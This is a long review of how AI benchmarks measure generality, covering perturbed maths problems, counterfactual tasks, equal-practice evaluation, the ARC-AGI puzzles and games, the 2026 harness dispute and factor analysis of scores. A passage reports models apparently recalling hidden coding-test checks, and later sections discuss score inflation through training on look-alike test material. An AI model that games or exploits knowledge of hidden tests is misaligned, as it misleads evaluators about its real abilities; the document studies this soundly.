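The falls in the "new names and numbers" column are the weakest evidence here. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a sampling error of about 3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues called the falls statistically significant for most models, but their test treated the original score as exact. They concede that the falls would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

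Extra conditions make a question harder as well as different. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a third price of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10 changes the answer to $18 and requires several more steps. Weaker models would lose points on such questions even if they had never seen GSM8K.

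The irrelevant detail adds no steps to the solution, yet every model did much worse with it. Two of them, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question before the test usually helped little. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that models match patterns and do not reason formally. A milder reading is that the models had learned that nearly every number in a school test question is there for a reason. On either reading, they had learned something about the test that does not hold for arithmetic in general.

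The drop in accuracy from changing names and numbers in school arithmetic problems has since become very small. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 problems from the same collection. When the model reasoned step by step, the changes lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, and its answers to 1.8% of the problems went from right to wrong. Letting it write and run code did not make it less sensitive to the changes. The experiment did not add irrelevant details to the problems, so it does not show whether these still mislead newer models.

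The gap remains on harder material. *VeRA* (2026) generated fresh versions of questions from several benchmarks and tested 16 models on them. Scores fell only on questions from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest whose past papers are widely available online. They did not fall on a comparably hard benchmark that fewer people use. This suggests that the models did better on the original AIME questions because they were familiar with them, not because the fresh versions were harder.

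Programming tests give more cause for concern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites MaxxBench, a benchmark on which strong results fell sharply after small changes to a task's requirements or starting code. The paper also looked for signs that models know the contents of hidden tests, the private checks that decide whether a solution passes. In a task about musical harmony, researchers wrote the start of the reasoning for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, which then listed four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks but the instructions never mention. With this method, they found possible recall on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for the earlier Kimi K3. In ordinary runs, they found it on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. The 2024 finding that leading models hardly overfit therefore can't be assumed to hold for every leading model and every test in late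 2026.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made a larger change. They took 11 tasks that models did well on and altered an assumption behind each, while keeping the general method of solution the same. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. These are some of GPT-4's scores, in per cent, when it reasoned step by step:

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual score | Changed score |
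|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Work out what a program prints | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Draw logical conclusions | Premises mostly fit common sense | Premises violate common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |

A model might fail because it didn't understand the new rule. To check, the researchers also asked easier questions that depended on the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of its trouble with base-9 addition.

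GPT-4's skill carried over much better on some tasks than on others. On the addition task, where guessing gets almost nothing, it kept about 39% of its usual score. On the chess task, guessing gets 50%. GPT-4 scored 37.8 points above that with the normal position and 3.6 points above it with the swapped pieces, so it kept only about a tenth of its advantage over guessing. A person who knows how bishops and knights move would need more time with the new position but would still do better than guessing.

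Among the changed rules, GPT-4 did better on the more familiar ones. It scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, both common in computing, but 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. It also improved quickly when given worked examples. One example raised its score in base 8 from 60% to 97%, and sixteen raised its score in base 9 to 88%. If intelligence is defined as efficiency in learning new skills, this improvement should count in GPT-4's favour, although it caught up with its base-10 score only in base 8.

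Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist. Models that did better under the usual rules generally also did better under the changed ones, so they advise against dismissing ordinary benchmarks. One exception was a task about the positions of objects, where GPT-4 scored highest with the usual compass directions but lost the most when they changed.

Other researchers have disputed how general the failure is. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave evidence that language models could solve analogies between strings of letters even with a shuffled alphabet, which critics had argued they could not do.

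The gap was still there in late 2025, at least in small models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) scored 74.8% on ordinary questions and 41.2% when the premises contradicted what it knew. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Both tended to answer from the familiar fact instead of the stated premise. Models of this size are a poor guide to the leading systems of 2026, and so is GPT-4. The evidence that gaps have closed comes mostly from school arithmetic problems with the numbers changed, so whether they have also closed for changed rules needs to be tested separately.

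### Giving every model the same practice

These experiments don't show whether one model has practised a type of task more than another, because a model that has worked through half a million arithmetic problems will also do well on newly written ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whose MMLU result came up earlier, dealt with this by giving every model the same practice before the test.

They compared 56 models, divided into those trained before and after November 2023, and fitted this formula to the scores:

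accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same further training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly and newer ones only a little, so θ shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

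Two further experiments suggest that the newer models had practised the task and had not just memorized test questions. In the first, the researchers gave older models this practice, and those models then led the same models without it by about as much as newer models had led older ones. In the second, they changed the format of the questions. Newer models had no lead on two other tests until the researchers rewrote them in MMLU's format, which lists the possible answers under letters. The newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed the list of answers. Newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

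This kind of practice can begin at the earliest stage of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and, by default, keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the text. Training on this text can raise a benchmark score even if the text contains none of the test questions.

Equal practice also changes how models rank. On GSM8K, it moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one model by 21. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Equal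 practice raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs before the practice and 88% after it, so much of their apparent disagreement had come from uneven preparation.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models that developers had tuned for mathematical reasoning. They first trained each model on a single question with a known answer. Then they had it answer the benchmark's other questions many times and rewarded answers that matched its most common one. Before this training, tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 27 points higher than the untuned original. Afterwards the gap almost vanished. Because the training used the test's own questions, though without the answers, Wang and Heckel also trained the models on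 one half of a test and scored them on the other half. The results hardly changed.

They infer that the original model already had most of the reasoning ability. The practice may have taught it some, but one known answer is very little to learn from. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept their lead after all the models had practised, so some of the gains from tuning came from more than familiarity with the task.

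This finding is more awkward than contamination for a claim of progress toward AGI. The model hasn't seen the test questions and really can do the task, but its higher score reflects what its developers chose to train it on more than how it would handle something else. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think forbidding such training is futile. They compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organizers let everyone do. *Leaderboard Incentives* offers a proof in support of having evaluators tune every model before testing. Under present rules, competing developers never reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could gain by changing strategy alone. If evaluators tune every model first, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

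To use this method, evaluators need suitable practice material, enough computing power and permission to retrain the model, which is why these studies used models with downloadable weights and not the leading closed ones. The score after practice shows how well a model could do with preparation, but someone who wants to use the model today cares about its score without that preparation.

### Small changes and new kinds of problem

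All these alterations stay close to tasks that developers already know. A freshly written arithmetic problem is new to the model but of a type familiar to its developers, so it tests what Chollet calls system-centric generalization, not developer-aware generalization. Base-9 addition departs further from familiar tasks, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is not a novel concept and that they can't guarantee it is absent from the training data. A model could pass every test described here and still be unable to solve a new kind of problem.

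A correct answer to an altered question shows more when the original method no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple changes, which leave the method intact, from hard ones, which alter little of the wording but make the method fail. Suppose a question asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A well-known shortcut is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, giving 50 pairs that each add up to 101, or 5,050 in total. The shortcut still works if 100 is changed to 200, but not if the question asks for the sum of the prime numbers from 1 to 100. A model that has only memorized the shortcut can therefore answer the first altered question but not the second.

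Failures are more informative, as long as the altered question is no harder than the original and the model understood it, but both conditions are hard to guarantee. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that new numbers change a problem's mathematical constraints, and the ImageNet experiment showed that a slight difference in difficulty can lower every model's score by more than ten points. Where researchers have controlled for difficulty, as with the new arithmetic problems of 2024, a large drop in score is good evidence that the original score overstated the model's skill. It does not show that the model had no skill, as Phi-2's results demonstrate.

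Keeping the new questions secret helps prevent models from memorizing them, but developers can still train models on questions of the same type. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports this problem for the ARC puzzles.

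## The ARC puzzles and games

The longest-running attempt to test AI systems directly on unfamiliar tasks is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019 alongside his theory of intelligence. The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), are puzzles with coloured grids, and the third, ARC-AGI-3 (2026), is a set of small video games. AI systems did badly on each version at first, although people needed no training for it. By November 2026, one family of models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, had scored above 95% on all three, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

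### A grid puzzle

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and a language model receives them as digits. The invented puzzle below is much smaller. A 0 is an empty cell, 3 is green, 6 is magenta, and slashes separate the rows.

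| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 300 / 006 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 306 |
| Example 2 | 300 / 600 / 000 | 000 / 300 / 600 |
| Test | 030 / 060 / 600 | ? |

A solver might guess that coloured cells fall until something stops them, which fits both examples. The first example would also fit a rule that coloured cells jump to the bottom row, but in the second, two coloured cells share a column and only one ends up at the bottom. In the test, the 6 on the left is already at the bottom. The 6 in the middle column falls one row and the 3 lands on top of it, so the answer is 000 / 030 / 660.

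ARC puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can block one another, and no language or school knowledge. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help, and two or three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but may require the solver to combine several rules or apply them in order. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

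### A game

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player can press one of a few keys or click on a cell of the coloured grid. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

In the first level of a hypothetical game in this format, the player sees a blue square, some grey walls and an orange frame. The player presses a key and the square moves up one cell, and a few more presses reveal the other directions. The frame is the only other thing that stands out, so the player steers the square into it, and the level ends. In the second level the frame is red, and nothing happens when the blue square enters it. The square turns red when it crosses a red patch in one corner, and the level then ends when it enters the frame. In the third level a bar at the edge of the screen shrinks with every move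 and the level restarts when the bar runs out, so the player has to plan a short route from the patch to the frame.

The player has had to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan, which are the four abilities the foundation wants to test. Later levels in the real games also build on rules from earlier ones. The designers had programs press keys at random to check that luck is not enough to win. They wanted random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, though they were more lenient with the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In one public game, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts.

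An AI system receives each picture as text and replies with its next action. The foundation tells the system in a prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but does not tell it how it will be scored.

### Human baselines and the efficiency score

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a testing centre in San Francisco. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some untrained people could solve each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. Six or more people did solve many of the games.

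To set the baseline for a level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took and picks the one in the middle. (If the number of people is even, it picks the slower of the two in the middle.) People who gave up don't count, so the baseline describes a typical successful player. The score for each level is

S = [ min(1.15, h / a) ]²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI system took. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, and levels that the system didn't finish score zero. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

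Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions and an AI system takes 40. Its score for the level is (20/40)², or 25%. Without the squaring it would get 50%, which the foundation considered too generous. These are the scores of several imaginary systems in a game with five levels:

| Levels finished | Actions compared with the baseline | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| All five | The same number | 100% |
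| All five | Twice as many | 25% |
| The first three | The same number | 40% |
| Only the first | The same number | 6.7% |
| Only the first | Five times as many | 0.3% |

A system that solves the whole game slowly can score less than one that solves three levels quickly and then gets stuck, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that the system solved a quarter of the games. A score of 100% isn't the average person's score either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

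The efficiency score is meant to stop systems from winning by trying everything. StochasticGoose, the winning entry in a preview contest in summer 2025, scored 12.58% by learning which actions would change the picture and searching among them. According to the podcaster Tim Scarfe's notes on an interview with its makers, its performance collapsed once the organizers began to score efficiency.

Action counts are a partial version of Chollet's formula, which divides by both a system's prior knowledge and its experience. They measure the experience a system needs within the game, but not what it learned beforehand. A system that has practised on ten thousand similar games gets the same score as one that has never seen any, if both take the same number of actions.

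### The record on the grid puzzles

The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of simple grid operations that people had written for it. Programs of this kind dominated for another three years. Language models grew much larger over the same period but did not get good at the puzzles. According to the foundation, this is because a language model that answers immediately can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data.

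During the 2024 contest, the best score rose from 33% to 53.5% according to the foundation's later account, or 55.5% according to the announcement by ARC Prize (2024). The new technique was test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the test puzzle's examples before answering. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. By November 2026, models from several companies scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

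ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and scores fell back to near zero. No system on the public leaderboards was above 5% in early 2025, according to a blog post by the company IntuitionLabs, and o3 scored about 3%. The contest ran until November and drew 1,455 teams. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the best entry scored 24% at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. A team at the chip company NVIDIA built it using a fairly small model, computer-generated practice puzzles and test-time training.

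In December 2025 a startup called Poetiq reached 54% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a purpose-built harness. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq has a model write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix its errors. Six months later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%.

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 part with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% threshold, which nobody had reached in the two previous years. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), Chen's system ran offline on puzzles from the hidden part of the test.

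Contest scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. Contest entries run under tight limits on computing power, and their makers may design them for ARC alone. Commercial models run on their developers' computers. The foundation tests them on a set of puzzles it calls "semi-private" because it has to send the puzzles to those computers, though it requires the developers not to keep the data.

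### The record on the games

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games. Judging by the table of imaginary systems, a system could get a score like that by finishing the first level of each game very inefficiently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 30.2% two weeks later.

In early September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's "Standard" harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses the developer's own system for managing the model's memory. On 96% of levels it took fewer actions than the median human tester. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand, which it used to keep track of the game and plan. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher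 score.

By December the gap between the harnesses was still there, as Faisal's figures for two newer models show:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness can change which company leads. Under the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But Claude Fable 5.2's highest listed score was 97.7%, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%.

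The contest for systems that run offline was harder to win. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, came first with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

### The harness dispute

OpenAI started the public argument about harnesses on 29 July 2026, when it tried to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI found two causes in the foundation's harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

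In the imaginary game above, a model might work out on its twelfth move that the red patch changes the square's colour. By the thirteenth, it would still have a record of crossing the patch, but it would have lost that conclusion unless it had written it down in its notes. Without such notes, it would have to work out the game again at every turn.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarizes old material when space runs out. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of one public game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

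The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compared this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unreliable because OpenAI used the public games, while Opus 5's official score is for the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's April 2026 paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its later testing policy describes them as harder.

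The foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that a strong harness can reflect the ingenuity of the people who built it, and that its benefits may not carry over to other games. It decided to report general-purpose models without harnesses on its official leaderboard, since a true AGI should not need "task-specific external handholding".

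A perfect score on the public games is poor evidence that an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) can solve unfamiliar ones. People had already solved the public games, and ARC Prize itself published a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions. By the end of July, three agents on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had scored between 99% and 100% on the public games, according to their makers, one of them for $400. At least two had the model write a program that simulated the game and then used that program to plan.

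The two settings that OpenAI switched on, by contrast, contain no information about the games. Chollet accepted this in his reply. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or with knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. The foundation still had a second reason for a standard harness, to test everyone under the same conditions. Chollet acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons unequal, but he found this acceptable as long as the foundation reports the settings and the cost.

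A standard harness can also skew results, because it favors models that write their conclusions in their visible replies over models trained to rely on private reasoning. According to The Decoder, the two sides also disagreed about whether the foundation had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for Anthropic's models.

GPT-6 Astra's results help separate the effects of memory and reasoning. The two headline scores are the model's best, but they come from different reasoning-effort settings. At the "high" setting, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. From "medium" to "max", its score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, while it stayed above 98% at every setting with the adapter. This suggests that the model could already work out the games at medium effort, and that under the Standard harness it used much of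 the extra effort to make up for lost memory.

The foundation now reports both a Standard score and an adapter score. The Standard score measures how well a model copes with unfamiliar games when only its own written notes carry over between moves. The adapter score measures the model together with the memory system that its developer supplies. The Standard score has the advantage of comparing models under equal conditions, but the adapter score seems more relevant to how close AI systems are to AGI, because AGI is a property of a whole system and people also remember their thoughts between moves.

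### Practising for an unfamiliar test

The foundation believes leading models trained on many puzzles similar to its secret ones, whether or not their developers intended this. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC format, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train the model on the reasoning behind the correct solutions. Repeating these steps can produce millions of puzzles.

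A model asked for variations on the falling-cells puzzle might produce puzzles in which the cells rise, slide left, stick together or stop at a coloured line. If a secret test puzzle has cells that slide right until they hit a wall, the model will have practised something very close to it, even though nobody leaked the test. Practising on such variations works because they cover the type so densely that little is left to work out, even if each test puzzle is new.

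When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained grids of digits but never mentioned ARC or what the digits stood for. The model's reasoning nevertheless described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code ARC uses. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so the model's training data must have included ARC material. This doesn't prove that anyone deliberately prepared the model for the test, since ARC puzzles have been public since 2019 and are likely to be in the training data of any model trained on much of the internet.

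Small systems that do little besides solve these puzzles are better evidence that people can prepare a system for them. In the 2025 contest, ARC Prize gave its top paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million parameters that solves about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half that scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-1, and says that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the public test. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

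Nobody would call these systems general. Before AI systems did well on ARC-AGI-1, someone might reasonably have given a non-general system a 10% chance of doing so, as in the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule. That figure now looks too low, at least for a middling score, so a high score on the puzzles is weaker evidence of generality than it once seemed.

Practice can help with the games too. In *ARC-AGI Arcade*, the software company Agno gave a small Google model notes from a stronger model that had already played, and the small model's score rose from 37% to 96%. Most of a game's difficulty is in finding out how it works, so even a short set of notes can remove most of what the test is supposed to measure.

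The foundation tried to make this kind of preparation harder in ARC-AGI-3. It had published about ten ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for every one it kept private, but it published only 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games and kept 110 private. It also designed the private games to work differently from the public ones. There is some evidence that this had an effect. In its account of the contest's first milestone, ARC Prize reported that one of the leading contestants found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to the score on the private ones.

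Even if the test games are secret, a developer can generate thousands of games with similar controls and rules and train a model on them. The foundation's paper calls this a form of overfitting and says that the official leaderboard should discount it as far as possible. To guard against it, the foundation relies mainly on its trust relationships with developers and on a policy of testing mostly commercial models with revenue above $10 million a month. The theory is that developers with paying customers have a reason to care about more than one benchmark. But a company can satisfy its customers and still train on similar games, so outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-6 Astra's success came from flexible learning and how much from preparation.

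### Whether novelty wears off

Critics of the argument for new problems object that a new kind of problem becomes an established task as soon as someone publishes a test of it. The ARC series seems to fit this objection, because high scores have come sooner with each version. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3's result, ARC-AGI-2 lasted about fifteen months before a commercial model scored 89%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months before GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Developers may have become quicker at preparing for each new version, or AI systems may have become better at unfamiliar tasks in general. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

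The scores of models that took more than one version are more helpful. If a high score on the puzzles reflected a general ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, it should usually come with a decent score on the games. These figures from ARC Prize's results page are for models released between September and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
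| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are 2 points apart on the puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. The page doesn't state which harness was used for each score, and different harnesses could account for part of the difference. The games also require skills that the puzzles don't, such as remembering a long series of moves. Even so, by late 2026 a score of around 80% on ARC-AGI-2 was little help in judging whether a model could learn an unfamiliar game. To that extent, the critics are right that the puzzles had become an established task.

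Their argument is weaker for the first successes. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low for years while language models improved on most other tests, then rose sharply when reasoning models appeared. The foundation points out that reasoning models later became widely used programming tools. If o3's score had come only from practice on grid puzzles, there would have been no reason to expect much improvement elsewhere. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* takes a similar view, that models had saturated ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 by March 2026 but had needed real advances to do so.

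So the strength of the evidence from a novelty test seems to depend on when a system passes it and who built the system. A first pass by a general-purpose model is informative because few people have yet worked out how to prepare for the test. Two years later, a similar score from a small program designed for the same puzzles mainly shows that someone has learned to solve them. The objection is therefore a good reason to discount late passes, but a much weaker reason to ignore early ones.

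The foundation says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. It says this gap is by definition a moving target, so new versions are necessary as AI improves. It is already developing a fourth version to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

This reply works as a defence of the series, because an outdated test can still have been useful in its time. It also limits what any one version can prove. The designers build each version around something current systems do badly, so a score near zero at launch partly reflects their choice of test. A high score later shows that systems have closed one gap, and the designers then look for another. On this approach, the best sign of AGI would be that people can no longer find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, even when they try hard. How long it takes to find such tasks, and how long they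 stay hard for AI, may be more informative than the score on any single version.

### Claims before and after a pass

Before systems mastered ARC-AGI-2, its designers presented it as evidence that the field lacked something important. In late 2025 ARC Prize called it "the world's most important unbeaten benchmark" on its home page, and said that "scale is not enough" and that AGI still needed new ideas. In its results post that December, ARC Prize (2025) again said that AGI would need new ideas, while praising methods that repeatedly refine an answer.

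By April 2026, when scores on both sets of puzzles were high, the foundation said the two versions had signalled the arrival of AI agents that would transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. In the same paper, it argued that training on similar puzzles had probably inflated the scores of leading models. Both claims can be true if the early jump reflected a real new ability and the later gains came partly from such training. Reading only one of them gives a misleading idea of the foundation's view of the scores.

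The same April paper said the official leaderboard for the games was meant to help the public sense how close leading models were to human-level general intelligence. To beat the benchmark, a system had to match human efficiency, on average, across all the private games on first contact. The paper also said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach".

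Less than five months later, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on the semi-private half of those games. The foundation said so plainly but did not call the model an AGI or close to one. It repeated that the series measures a remaining gap and that its benchmarks have to advance along with AI. According to Faisal, the foundation linked the games in its December results to recent AI proofs of major mathematical results, which it thinks draw on the same abilities to find goals, plan, remember and explore.

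The foundation had never said that a system that passed would be an AGI. Its definition of AGI covers any skill that a human can learn, and 110 games can't show that a system can learn all of them. But the foundation presented scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability, so a score near 100% on the same test should be some evidence that AI has come closer to it.

It is reasonable to treat failure and success differently, because a system that can't do something ordinary people find easy lacks an ability that an AGI would need, whereas a system that succeeds has shown only that it has that one ability. The harness dispute weakens this reasoning, however. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% looked like a failure to learn, but much of the failure occurred because the test conditions kept the model from remembering. A low score on a new test is strong evidence of a missing ability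 only after someone has ruled out such causes. Someone must also rule out practice before a high score is strong evidence of generality.

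## Whether scores on one benchmark predict scores on another

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even though scores on the ARC puzzles and the ARC games don't match. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

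If scores on very different tests rise together, a gain on old tests is evidence that a model will also do better on tests nobody has written yet. This is a serious objection to the argument for new problems, which rests on the assumption that gains on established tasks fairly often fail to carry over. The strength of the evidence depends on why the scores rise together and how different the new test is from the old ones.

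### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single quantity, general intelligence, to explain this. Factor analysis, which grew out of his idea, describes many correlated measurements using a few underlying dimensions. In AI, a general capability factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in systems' scores across many benchmarks.

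Here are invented scores for four models on three tests, with two numbers calculated from them:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Images | General score | Coding versus images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 45 | −2.3 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 55 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 75 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 65 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Mathematics scores correlate at 0.8 with scores on each of the other tests, while coding and image scores correlate at 0.4 with each other. To get the general score, one first subtracts each test's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores does not dominate. Principal component analysis, a simple method related to factor analysis, then finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most from model to model. Here the weights are 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 for each of the others. The general score accounts for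 78% of the variation in the table. Another 20% comes from differences between coding and image results, with B relatively stronger at coding and C at images.

A dominant factor does not require very high correlations. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the general score accounts for this share of the variation:

share = [ 1 + (K − 1) × r ] / K

Ten tests with a correlation of only 0.5 give 55%.

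### A general factor in language models

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors, rather than one, fitted the scores best: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, which is the ability to predict the next words of a text. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, so a change that improves one ability may weaken another. The sample was small for this kind of analysis, and even the three-factor model fitted poorly.

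In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in humans. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in humans.

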